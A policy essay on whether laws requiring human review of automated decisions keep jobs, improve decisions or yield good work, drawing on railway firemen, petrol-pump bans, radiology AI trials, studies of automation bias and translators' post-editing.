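A rule requiring human review keeps few jobs because the employer controls most of what determines how many reviewers it needs. Under a law that covers only denials, like Washington's, the insurer can automate approvals and give reviewers a target of one minute per case. That cuts the number of jobs from 147 to 1 while keeping a person in the process. Lawmakers could set a minimum time for each review, but someone would have to check that reviewers spent it on the claim.

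A reserved-task rule keeps more jobs because a person must decide all one million claims, but better software still cuts the staff from 147 to 59.

Under a staffing rule, the time a decision takes doesn't matter:

jobs kept = machines × people required per machine × hours each machine runs ÷ hours one person works

If every lorry must carry a driver, one that runs 3,400 hours a year needs two drivers, however well it drives itself. The owner can cut drivers only by running fewer lorries or running them for fewer hours. A railway can also save a crew by joining two trains into one.

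Both formulas assume a fixed amount of work, but the amount can grow. If clerks take 6 minutes per claim instead of 15, the insurer would need two and a half times as many claims to keep all 147 busy. Such growth is unlikely in insurance, because cheaper processing doesn't cause more car crashes. It is more plausible in medicine, where doctors can order more scans.

### Firemen on diesel locomotives

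Firemen on steam locomotives shovelled coal and tended the fire. Diesel locomotives have no fire to tend, but American railroads employed firemen on them for decades because they had promised the firemen's union they would.

In 1937, the first national agreement put a fireman on nearly every diesel. This cost the railroads little at the time, because the large railroads had 218 diesels and 43,624 steam locomotives. Six of the nine railroads on the negotiating committee owned no diesels, according to the railroads' evidence in *Report to the President by Emergency Board No. 208* (1985). By 1960 diesels had replaced steam locomotives, and more than 40,000 firemen were riding on freight and yard engines that didn't need them.

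Time's *Railroads* reported in 1962 the railroads' claim that this and other make-work rules cost them $500 million a year. That figure came from the railroads' publicity campaign and covered much more than firemen. But a presidential commission agreed that year that thousands of the firemen were not essential to safety or efficiency, although it wanted to keep those on fast passenger trains.

The union refused to give up the jobs, and by the summer of 1963 a national strike was close. Congress sent the dispute to binding arbitration, and the arbitrators let the railroads eliminate 90% of the positions. Each fireman's treatment depended mostly on seniority. Those with more than ten years of service could keep working until they retired. Those with two to ten years kept their rights to the job unless the railroad moved them to a comparable one and guaranteed their earnings for five years.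 Most of the newest firemen had to leave with severance pay.

The railroads removed 18,000 firemen under the award, paid $36 million in separation benefits and gave comparable jobs to 1,200, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Brotherhood of Railroad Trainmen v. Akron & Barberton Belt Railroad Company* (1967), a federal appeals court ruling on what should happen after the award expired. The benefits averaged $2,000 for each person removed.

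The court let the job cuts stand, but thousands of firemen remained. Under a 1972 agreement, railroads trained firemen to become engineers (train drivers), which gave the railroads some reason to keep a job that had lost its original purpose. In 1985 the union was still arguing that engineers came from the ranks of firemen and that trains needed a trained second person in emergencies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Railroad Firemen’s Jobs Are a Thing of the Past*. About 5,000 of the jobs were left. Twenty-two years after the arbitrators had found the positions unnecessary, Presidential Emergency Board No. 208, which President Reagan had appointed to help settle the dispute, recommended ending them as people retired or moved to other work.

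The agreements let many older firemen stay until retirement, as the union wanted. They did much less for the newest firemen, who lost their jobs first, and nothing for young people who might have wanted to join later.

The railroads paid the firemen's wages and probably passed some of the cost on to customers. The agreements may also have harmed other railroad workers. The 1985 board thought that unnecessary posts made it harder for railroads to compete with lorries and so put well-paid jobs at risk. Total railroad employment fell from 2 million in 1920 to 780,000 in 1960, and the firemen's agreements were in force for much of that time. Firemen's wages are unlikely to explain most of the fall, but the agreements didn't protect railroad workers in general.

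### From five people on a train to two

Railroads cut other crew jobs more gradually. The average crew shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to the Eleventh Circuit appeals court's ruling in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). Unions agreed to some of these cuts. In 1991, for example, one union let Burlington Northern, which had used one or two brakemen on every train, run some trains with only one and others with none. The company said this would help it compete with lorries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Railroad Union Agrees to Smaller Crews* (1991).

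A federal rule now protects the two remaining crew members, the engineer and the conductor. Regulators began considering it in 2013, after an oil train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and killed 47 people. The Federal Railroad Administration proposed a rule in 2016 but withdrew it in 2019 because its accident data didn't show that one-person crews were less safe. It issued a new rule in 2024, which the Eleventh Circuit upheld on 11 August 2026 by two votes to one.

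Most trains already had two people aboard, so the rule prevents future cuts more than it creates jobs. It also has exceptions. Small and mid-sized railroads can continue one-person operations they had already run for at least two years, and can start new ones if the trains carry no hazardous materials. A large railroad needs the agency's approval and must show that one person would be at least as safe as two.

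If automatic controls improve enough, railroads could therefore meet the test and remove the conductor without any change in the law. BLET, the locomotive engineers' union, wants permanent protection. The National Taxpayers Union objects in *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* that even the present rule lacks good evidence that a second person is needed. The railroads complained in court that regulators had ignored "substantial" labour costs, which the railroads and their customers will have to pay.

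### Petrol pumps in New Jersey and Oregon

In 1968, 23 American states banned drivers from filling their own tanks. By 1992 only New Jersey and Oregon still did, and drivers elsewhere had mostly switched to self-service (Johnson and Romeo, *The Impact Of Self-Service Bans In The Retail Gasoline Market*, 2000). New Jersey's ban dates from 1949. According to the Knee Center's *The Odd Staying Power of NJ Filling Station Attendants* (2026), large stations asked for the ban when a small competitor offered self-service at lower prices, and argued that it would protect safety and jobs.

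Oregon's ban on self-service petrol probably kept a few thousand people employed. The Oregon Office of Economic Analysis' *Self Service Gas and Taxes* (2012) compared the state with neighbouring Washington, which allowed self-service. Oregon's petrol stations employed 9,810 people, about 2,400 more than they would have with as many station workers per resident as Washington. This estimate assumes that the ban accounts for the whole difference between the two states.

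Counting attendants alone gives a larger number. In May 2020 Oregon had 6,990 attendants who served cars and boats, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Their share of jobs in the state was almost five times the national share, at which Oregon would have had about 1,500. So Oregon seems to have had some 5,500 extra attendants but only 2,400 extra station workers. The figures come from different years, but one likely reason for the gap is that self-service stations hire more cashiers. Johnson and Romeo found that the bans on self-service slowed the spread of convenience stores at petrol stations. So the bans partly kept attendants in work instead of shop staff.

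Oregon's requirement that attendants pump gas raised prices for drivers. In *Self-service bans and gasoline prices*, Melo (2024) studied what happened when the state allowed self-service in its rural counties in 2018. Prices fell by 4.4 cents a gallon compared with counties where the ban remained, which would save a household with three drivers about $90 a year. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Melo expects a larger effect in cities and in New Jersey, where wages are higher.

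If Oregon's 3 million or so drivers each bought 656 gallons a year, the national average that Melo uses, an extra 4.4 cents a gallon would cost them about $87 million a year in total. Divided by 2,400 jobs, that is roughly $36,000 per job, somewhat more than the $28,240 that an Oregon attendant earned on average in 2020. In return, drivers could stay in their cars when it rained. Johnson and Romeo found that the bans gave small stations little protection, although that had been one of the stated aims.

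Oregon ended its general ban on self-service gas in August 2023, after 72 years. In 2022, employers had 596 vacancies for attendants and described 93% of them as difficult to fill, according to Portland Monthly's *Oil Crisis* (2024). A union that represents some grocery workers is nevertheless campaigning to reverse the change.

In the 16 Oregon counties outside the rural group, stations that offer self-service must still keep attendants at half their pumps and charge the same price at all of them, according to the State of Oregon's *Self-Serve Fueling*. This may be why the number of attendants has fallen only modestly, to 6,080 in May 2024, according to WageDex's *Automotive and Watercraft Service Attendants in Oregon*, which republishes official data. That is 13% below the 2020 figure. In New Jersey, where self-service is still banned, the number fell by about 5%, to the 9,690 given in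 America by Numbers' *Automotive and Watercraft Service Attendants Salary in New Jersey*.

New Jersey's ban on self-service gas has survived because it is popular. In 2019 Governor Phil Murphy said that trying to end it would be "political suicide", according to The Conversation's *Why Jersey girls and guys still don't pump their own gas*.

### Why radiologists are still in demand

Firemen and petrol attendants kept jobs that employers wanted to cut. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, are in a different position because hospitals can't hire enough of them. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, since AI would do the work better within five to ten years. In 2025 American radiologists earned an average of $571,000, according to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez,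 2026), and hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment in radiology to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

Radiologists are still in demand mainly because there are more scans to read. The population is ageing, doctors are ordering more imaging, and too few new radiologists are finishing their training, according to Reed Smith's *Why is AI not replacing the demand for radiologists services*.

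AI also saved less time than its makers promised, according to Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026). Most tools detect one kind of problem on one kind of scan, while a radiologist has to notice anything that might be wrong. Dark Daily reports that accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points when a hospital's scanners or patients differ from those in the training data. These weaknesses could fade quickly as more general models improve, so they are a poor basis for predicting employment in the 2030s.

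Licensing and liability helped keep a doctor involved in each scan. American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology by 2025, but only a few medical imaging tools could work without a physician, according to Understanding AI's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. A developer faces fewer obstacles if a doctor checks the output. A radiologist writing in AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* argues that radiologists' salaries are less than 1% of hospital operating costs, so replacing them would save little compared with the liability for missed diagnoses. The writer has an interest in this conclusion, but a hospital's lawyers might well agree with it.

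It is hard to say how many jobs these rules have saved. Economists would need to compare similar hospitals with and without a requirement for a doctor to find out. With so many vacancies, few hospitals would have laid off radiologists anyway. The rules have probably mattered more for new work, because without them hospitals might have given some of the additional scans to software instead of trying to hire more doctors.

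### Nearly half the reading, gone

The best evidence of how much AI can reduce radiologists' reading comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or screening with AI. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

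This cut the radiologists' screen-reading workload by 44%, about what the design implies. If 10 of every 100 women get the top score, radiologists do 110 readings instead of 200, a cut of 45%.

The final results suggest that this didn't harm the women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screening rounds, which include those that screening had missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. That difference could easily be chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that the AI method was not meaningfully worse. Screening with AI also caught a larger share of the cancers, 80.5% compared with 73.8%, with no increase in false alarms.

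With a 44% cut in reading work, the number of mammograms would have to grow by 79% to keep the same readers equally busy. Sweden already invites all women aged 40 to 74 for screening, so growth on that scale is unlikely. But breast radiologists are scarce in Sweden and have other work to do, so hospitals can use the saved time without dismissing anyone. Many Swedish regions have started to adopt the method, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

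A person still read every mammogram in the trial. In the example of 100 women, 90 of the 110 remaining readings are of mammograms with scores of 1 to 9. A law requiring a radiologist to read every mammogram would keep those 90 readings, but if the law required one only for mammograms with the highest score, all 90 could be dropped, leaving radiologists with 20 readings instead of the original 200.

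### How employers get around the rules

Some employers can comply with these rules by hiring people where pay is lower. If a state required people to decide insurance claims, an insurer might hire them in another state or country. A rule that depends on where the customer lives is harder to avoid than one that depends on where the office is, because the insurer can't move its customers. But unless the rule also limits where reviewers can work, the jobs may still go elsewhere. New Jersey's petrol attendants have more protection because their work has to be done at the pump.

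The work can also move to a competitor that the rule doesn't cover. Agreements on train crews did not apply to lorries, so a factory could avoid paying for a fireman by sending its goods by road.

Employers can also get around a rule by having customers do the work. Basker, Foster and Klimek (2017), in *Customer-Employee Substitution*, used census data from American petrol stations between 1977 and 1992. They found that self-service stations employed about a quarter fewer attendants per pump than similar full-service stations. Much of the apparently higher productivity came from unpaid work by drivers, which the official figures leave out.

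Cash machines, online travel bookings and self-checkouts have also shifted work from employees to customers. An insurer could do the same by asking customers to photograph the damage, enter the details and answer the questions that a clerk used to ask. A rule that only a person may decide a claim wouldn't prevent this, although it would leave the clerk with a much shorter task. New Jersey prevents it at petrol stations by fining people who fill their own tanks, $50 to $250 for a first offence and $500 for later ones, but few governments would want to fine people for filling in their own insurance forms.

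Basker and colleagues found that under 5% of pumps were self-service in places that banned self-service, compared with about 70% elsewhere. Where it was allowed, stations were more likely to offer it if the minimum wage was higher, which suggests they were trying to save on labour. A rule that makes staff more expensive without requiring employers to keep them could therefore speed up the switch to self-service.

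Employers can also keep a person but give that person more machines to watch. Union Pacific considered moving conductors from trains to trucks, so that each could drive to any train that had a problem. It planned a test in Nebraska of how quickly conductors could respond, according to Railway Age's *UP, SMART-TD Ratify Agreement*. Trains' *UP, union reach agreement to maintain two-person crews on much of railroad* (2023) reports that the company dropped the idea in a 2023 agreement that kept two-person crews on much of its network.

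Remote supervision may need many people at first. Andrew Moriarity, a radiologist, told Issue Number One that early self-driving cars needed twice as many people as ordinary cars, and thought AI in healthcare was at a similar stage. As the machines become more reliable, each person can watch more of them. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 lorries each run 3,400 hours a year, which is two full-time drivers' work. With a driver in every cab, the fleet needs 2,000 drivers. It needs 200 remote supervisors if each can watch ten lorries at once, and 40 if each can watch fifty.

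The number of jobs a staffing rule keeps therefore depends on its wording. A law that requires a driver "in the vehicle" would keep all 2,000 jobs as long as the company keeps the same number of lorries, while one that requires only "a human operator" might keep 40. Even the federal rule on train crews exempts trains controlled by a remote operator.

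## Does a required human reviewer make decisions better?

People usually decide better with AI than without it. But in the recent medical trials that also tested the AI alone, it did at least as well as doctors using it, and often better.

This matters for jobs because most human-in-the-loop rules rest on safety, and that reason for keeping a reviewer disappears if the reviewer adds nothing.

### When a second look helps

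Reviewers can improve on a machine only by changing some of its decisions. To do that well, they have to notice that something is wrong, know or find out the right answer, have enough time, and be free to overrule the machine without fear of punishment. They also risk changing decisions that were right. The effect of a review is therefore

net gain = (share of decisions the machine gets wrong × share of those the reviewer corrects) − (share the machine gets right × share of those the reviewer spoils)

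Suppose the software at Ruth's old insurer gets 100 of every 1,000 claims wrong. A reviewer who corrects half of the errors and mistakenly overturns 3% of the right decisions fixes 50 claims and gets 27 wrong, a net gain of 23. If the insurer then buys better software that gets only 20 claims wrong, the same reviewer fixes 10 and gets 29 wrong, so customers would be better off without the review. At these rates, the review stops helping once the software gets fewer than about 57 claims in 1,000 wrong.

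### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias affects experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors and AI, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate. Each mammogram came with a suggestion that the radiologists believed was from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Real systems make far fewer errors and no patients were at risk, so we can't use the experiment to estimate how often this happens in hospitals.

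People can also rely too much on an AI when it flags nothing. Taib and colleagues tested ten British radiology readers on mammograms that included cancers the AI had missed. The typical reader found 71% of those cancers unaided but only 39% with the AI. Training may not prevent such mistakes. In a trial by Qazi and colleagues, doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when the AI's suggestions contained errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the course might still have reduced the harm.

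The opposite mistake is to give a machine's output too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) call this automation neglect in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays, sometimes with predictions from a 2019 AI model and sometimes with the patient's clinical history, and measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average.

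The radiologists moved towards the AI's view, but not far enough. They also treated its prediction and their own reading as separate evidence, although both came from the same X-ray. The predictions improved their assessments when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and worsened them when it was unsure. Clinical history, which the AI didn't have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases are best given to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist using the AI.

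Green (2021) argued in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that lawmakers had overlooked these problems. Of the 41 laws and policy documents Green surveyed, 20 restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 emphasised human discretion and 7 called for "meaningful" human involvement. None of the seven defined "meaningful" precisely. In the research Green reviewed, police in London greatly overestimated the accuracy of facial recognition matches. American judges often overruled risk scores, but typically to detain people recommended for release, and many were harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

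Some evidence suggests that human reviewers can help. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overruled many of their screening tool's errors. Much of the research also involved crude algorithms, so it can't establish how well people would oversee current models.

### Does a person plus AI beat AI alone?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The combination tended to do better when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse when the AI was more accurate.

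Generative AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 newer papers and found that people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But they trailed whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 36th. The second estimate comes from only 171 comparisons, because most of the experiments didn't test the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, with only small checks by the researchers. The second comparison also sets a demanding standard, since an employer may not know in advance whether the person or the AI will do better.

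Four medical trials tested AI assistance. In a 2024 trial described by Sánchez, Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose with or without GPT-4. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) had 70 doctors work with a version of GPT-4 that compared its own assessment with theirs. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) showed 46 dermatology doctors an AI answer, with sources, after they had answered a question themselves. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, on difficult cases with or without suggestions from GPT-5.

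| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% to 85% | 87% or 90% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 71% | 83% | 88% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37% | 58% | 77% |

The first two rows show scores for the quality of the doctors' reasoning, and the last two show the share of correct answers. Everett and colleagues gave two figures for the AI alone and found no statistically clear difference between it and the doctors who used it.

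The 88% accuracy for the AI alone in the dermatology trial is calculated from the published counts. The AI was right in 644 of 736 answers and wrong in 92. The doctors' final answer was right in 31 of the cases the AI got wrong, but wrong in 67 of the cases it got right, so the doctors using the AI gave 36 fewer correct answers than the AI alone.

The kidney specialists mostly went wrong by trusting the AI too little. In 178 cases, a doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right, but the doctor switched to a correct answer in only 85 of them. Of the 69 answers that were right at first, doctors changed only one to a wrong answer after a mistaken suggestion.

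AI may help doctors more with some decisions than with others. In a second trial by Goh and colleagues, 92 doctors decided how to manage patients' care. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it and took about two minutes longer per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. But *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that even in this trial, doctors with GPT-4 did not reliably outperform GPT-4 alone.

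These results come from written cases, in which someone has already examined the patient and selected the relevant facts, so they don't show that a hospital could do without doctors. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of clinical studies in which language models outperformed people in only a third of direct comparisons, and did so less often when the tasks were more realistic. Ruth's old job was more like the trials, because most of the facts about a claim arrived on a form.

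For some narrow medical tasks, AI can already work without a specialist's review. In a trial Sánchez describes, an AI system screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease. It correctly identified 87% of those who had the disease and 91% of those who didn't, which met the targets set with the American regulator.

### Reviewers at work

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12%. They may have learned when to trust the AI, or they may have checked it less carefully. Patients' death rate didn't change, but because radiologists read all the scans, we can't tell how the AI would have done alone.

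The number of scans rose by 16% while each radiologist's monthly volume nearly doubled, so fewer radiologists must have been reading these scans each month. The others may have spent the time on other work.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) examines cases in which a court can rule against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit, once a reviewer has checked that the claim meets the legal requirements. With an AI assistant, reviewers were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took over 25% less time. This is good evidence for giving reviewers AI, but the study compares reviewers with and without help, so it doesn't show whether they improve on the AI's own decisions. The time saved also means a court could handle the same cases with fewer reviewers.

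*Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that oversight in public services depends partly on which of a system's outputs reach a reviewer. A benefits office that sent only refusals to a person, as Washington's law does for health insurance, would miss payments that its software had wrongly approved. The paper's small experiment did not test the reviewers.

### Do reviewers lose their skill?

Reviewers who rely on AI may become worse at spotting its errors. The most direct evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopies in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues. Nineteen experienced doctors at four centres had begun using AI that points out possible growths. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without AI.

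The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or something else may have changed at the centres. The study also can't show whether any loss of skill would last. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the researchers concluded only that regular exposure to AI "might reduce" detection when doctors work without it.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors before, during and after their use of AI. The experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped, a difference that could easily be chance. The less experienced doctors also did no worse, although three of the seven performed 25 or fewer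 colonoscopies in the last phase. The trial could also have missed a decline in spotting smaller growths, which the Polish study counted. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* interprets another colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues as reassuring too.

These doctors all still carried out the procedure themselves, whereas someone who only approves an insurer's automated decisions gets much less practice. Ruth could draw on fourteen years of deciding claims, but a new reviewer who had never decided one by hand might struggle to recognise a bad decision.

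### Reasons to keep a person anyway

A human decision can be worth having even if it is no more accurate than an automated one. One reason is accountability, since a doctor or judge can be questioned and disciplined. But the law can hold a company responsible for its software without requiring a reviewer. Green warns that a nominal reviewer may even weaken accountability by letting agencies and software vendors pass the blame to front-line staff.

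People also need an explanation of a decision and a real chance to challenge it. Automated systems often provide neither. An appeal to someone who can change the result would help without requiring a person to make every decision. If 5% of the customers denied by the large insurer with 100,000 denials a year appealed, and each appeal took an hour, three full-time employees could handle them all, compared with the 147 clerks needed to decide every claim by hand. Green also objects that appeals burden people already harmed by a bad decision, many of whom don't know how to appeal.

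Dignity is a stronger reason to have a person make the decision in the first place. Green cites the philosophical argument that individual justice requires human judgment when a decision depends on ethics and context. He also cites research in which people found it dehumanising to be judged by an algorithm. A judge may show mercy for a reason that no rule anticipated. It is hard to rebut this argument with accuracy statistics, because people may not agree on a correct sentence to compare with the judge's.

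Research on judges and risk scores shows that a human decision isn't necessarily fairer than an algorithm's. A defendant might reasonably prefer a consistent algorithm to a prejudiced judge. The argument that dignity requires a human decision is weaker for a claim about a cracked windscreen than for a prison sentence. Where it does apply, the reviewer has to actually consider the case, so approving a machine's proposal in one minute would not be enough.

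### Which rule designs have evidence behind them?

The evidence somewhat supports rules that require reviewers to use independent evidence. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, clinical history improved the radiologists' accuracy, although it didn't test a legal requirement. California's SB 947 doesn't require such evidence.

One way to try to keep reviewers independent is to have them decide before they see the machine's answer. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who did this scored no better overall than those who saw the AI's answer first, and did worse on the final diagnosis and next steps. There were also signs that the doctors' answers had influenced the AI's assessment, which was meant to be independent.

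Dividing the work between people and AI looks more promising. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though those experiments may have differed in other ways. The Swedish breast-screening trial divided the work this way, using software to select which mammograms needed a second radiologist. This approach keeps people on the parts of a task where they seem to help most, but it usually leaves them with less work.

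A minimum time per case could plausibly help, but there is less evidence for it. Doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues spent more than ten minutes on each case, far longer than an insurer might allow for approving a claim. But the researchers recorded the time without varying it, so the trial can't show whether a minimum would improve decisions.

The evidence on requiring AI to explain its answers is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI that gave explanations. In the dermatology trial, however, sources made wrong answers more persuasive. Doctors who were right when the AI was wrong kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did.

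Sánchez proposes monitoring how often reviewers overrule the machine and regularly testing how well they work without it, but describes both ideas as untested. A low rate of overruling could mean that reviewers approve everything or that the machine is rarely wrong. Adding some cases with known errors, as researchers already do in experiments, would help distinguish the two.

Even a careful reviewer can miss a fault that shows up only across many cases. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. A later study of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had seen the alerts one patient at a time, so they couldn't see how often the model was wrong.

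Green would therefore require a government agency to publish evidence that both its algorithm and its human oversight work, and to win public approval, before using them for important decisions. This approach is also untested. It could protect more jobs than an ordinary review rule, because staff would keep making the decisions themselves until the agency had that evidence.

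## Are the jobs that such rules keep good jobs?

The jobs that such rules keep are often not good ones. Most human-in-the-loop rules require a person to review a decision but let the employer set that person's pay, pace and authority. Ruth's insurer could keep her as a reviewer on her old salary and expect her to approve 480 claims a day, at one minute each. Review work can be well paid and interesting, but that seems to depend on reviewers having some bargaining power or on limits to what the employer can demand.

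### From translating to correcting

Translation is the best-documented case of a skilled job turning into review work. Agencies now often send freelancers a machine translation to correct, a task called post-editing, instead of a text to translate. Both translation companies and freelancers use machine translation in more than half of their professional work, according to ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025).

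Agencies pay less for post-editing because they expect it to be quicker. A Czech subtitle translator quoted in the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* saw one big agency's rate drop from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video. Another translator, who works on legal, financial and academic texts, said agencies had cut rates by about half. *Lost in compensation* (Girletti and Lefer, 2025), a survey of freelancers in Belgium, found a gap of about 40%. The last column of the table shows how much faster a translator has to work to earn the same per hour.

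| Work | Rate for translating | Rate for post-editing | Speed needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech subtitles, one agency | $5.00 a minute of video | $1.50 a minute of video | 3.3 times |
| Legal, financial and academic texts | Full rate | About half | 2 times |
| Belgian agencies, average | €0.10 a word | €0.06 a word | 1.7 times |

Checking a machine translation carefully may not be that much faster than translating from scratch. The translator has to read the original and the machine's version side by side, which one translator told the Financial Times was two or three times harder than translating. If post-editing makes someone one and a half times as fast, halving their rate per word leaves them with 25% less per hour. They can make up the difference by checking less carefully, but then there is little point in having a person check. Wage insurance wouldn't help them, because they haven't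 lost a job.

Sakamoto, Van Laar and colleagues (2025), in *Translators' Work-Related Quality of Life*, surveyed 381 freelance members of Britain's Institute of Translation and Interpreting in summer 2024. On a scale from 1 to 5, their enjoyment of post-editing averaged 2.36. Those who did more of it felt less in control of their work and less fairly paid, thought their jobs made poorer use of their skills, and reported lower wellbeing. Post-editing may not have caused all of these differences, since translators who can't find better clients probably accept more of it.

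Post-editing made up less than a quarter of these translators' work on average. They rated their working lives slightly higher than British academics had in 2019, and 66% expected to stay in the profession for at least five years. Girletti and Lefer also cite a 2024 European survey in which about 70% of respondents said their rates had held steady or risen.

More recent evidence is gloomier. Bowker and Rodrigues (2026), in *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, surveyed members of Quebec's professional association in late 2025. Most said their work was shifting towards post-editing, and 29% were thinking of leaving the profession because of AI. People worried about AI may have been more likely to respond, but nearly all respondents were certified translators. Quebec reserves that title for people with the right qualifications, but this restriction evidently hasn't protected their work.

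Translators also have less work. Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) found in *Lost in translation* that translator employment declined in parts of the United States where more people used Google Translate. They compared 695 local labour markets in the years after 2010, so most of the period they studied predates today's AI. Translators' share of American employment is now almost 20% below its peak, and their typical pay has fallen below the average for all workers, according to the Financial Times. The number of new translation projects on large online marketplaces fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's release.

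Many experienced translators refuse to post-edit at the new rates, and people with less skill are taking their place. Some companies have stopped using post-editors altogether. A law requiring a human check would prevent that. But unless it also required agencies to use qualified reviewers and give them enough time, agencies could comply by hiring the cheapest people available.

### Doctors with four minutes a case

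Doctors with professional salaries may not get enough time to review cases either. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reported that the American health insurer tracked every minute its doctors spent deciding whether to pay for care. One of them, Debby Day, said managers cared more about speed than accuracy and threatened to fire her. According to Ethical Psychology (2024), she said the company expected doctors to review some cases in as little as four minutes. Cigna replied that the dashboard behind these accounts was inaccurate and that it was reassessing its use.

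Nurses prepared the cases and recommended a decision. To accept a denial, a doctor only had to paste in the nurse's wording, according to an extract on beSpacific. Day read patients' records and medical studies first, so she fell behind colleagues who didn't. She was checking nurses' recommendations, but someone reviewing software's recommendations under the same targets would have the same reason to accept them.

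Another Cigna doctor denied about 60,000 claims in one month, according to company records seen by ProPublica. Even a doctor who did nothing else would have had about ten seconds for each. At Aetna, another large insurer, one doctor could rule on 10,000 cases a year, or about one every ten minutes, according to court testimony that ProPublica cites. A law that required only a doctor's decision would count both doctors' work as human review.

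Review work can also be dull when reviewers aren't rushed. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they checked an AI assistant's conversations with statistics students. The tutors had to review only five conversations a week and mostly found the work tolerable. But they disliked the repetition and couldn't tell whether their corrections made a difference.

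The researchers then added a filter that let tutors choose which conversations to review, which made the work more interesting, and a way to share examples, which gave them more contact with colleagues. Neither change removed the tutors' doubts about whether the work mattered. That may be because the lecturer wanted to test the quality of their feedback first and used it to update the assistant only once. Eight part-time tutors can't represent reviewers in general, but their experience suggests that employers would need to show reviewers what happens to their corrections.

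### Who takes the blame?

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a person who seems to be in charge of an automated system, but has little control over what goes wrong, can end up taking the blame. Elish compares this person to the front of a car, which is designed to crumple in a crash and protect the people inside, except that the person protects the system and the company behind it.

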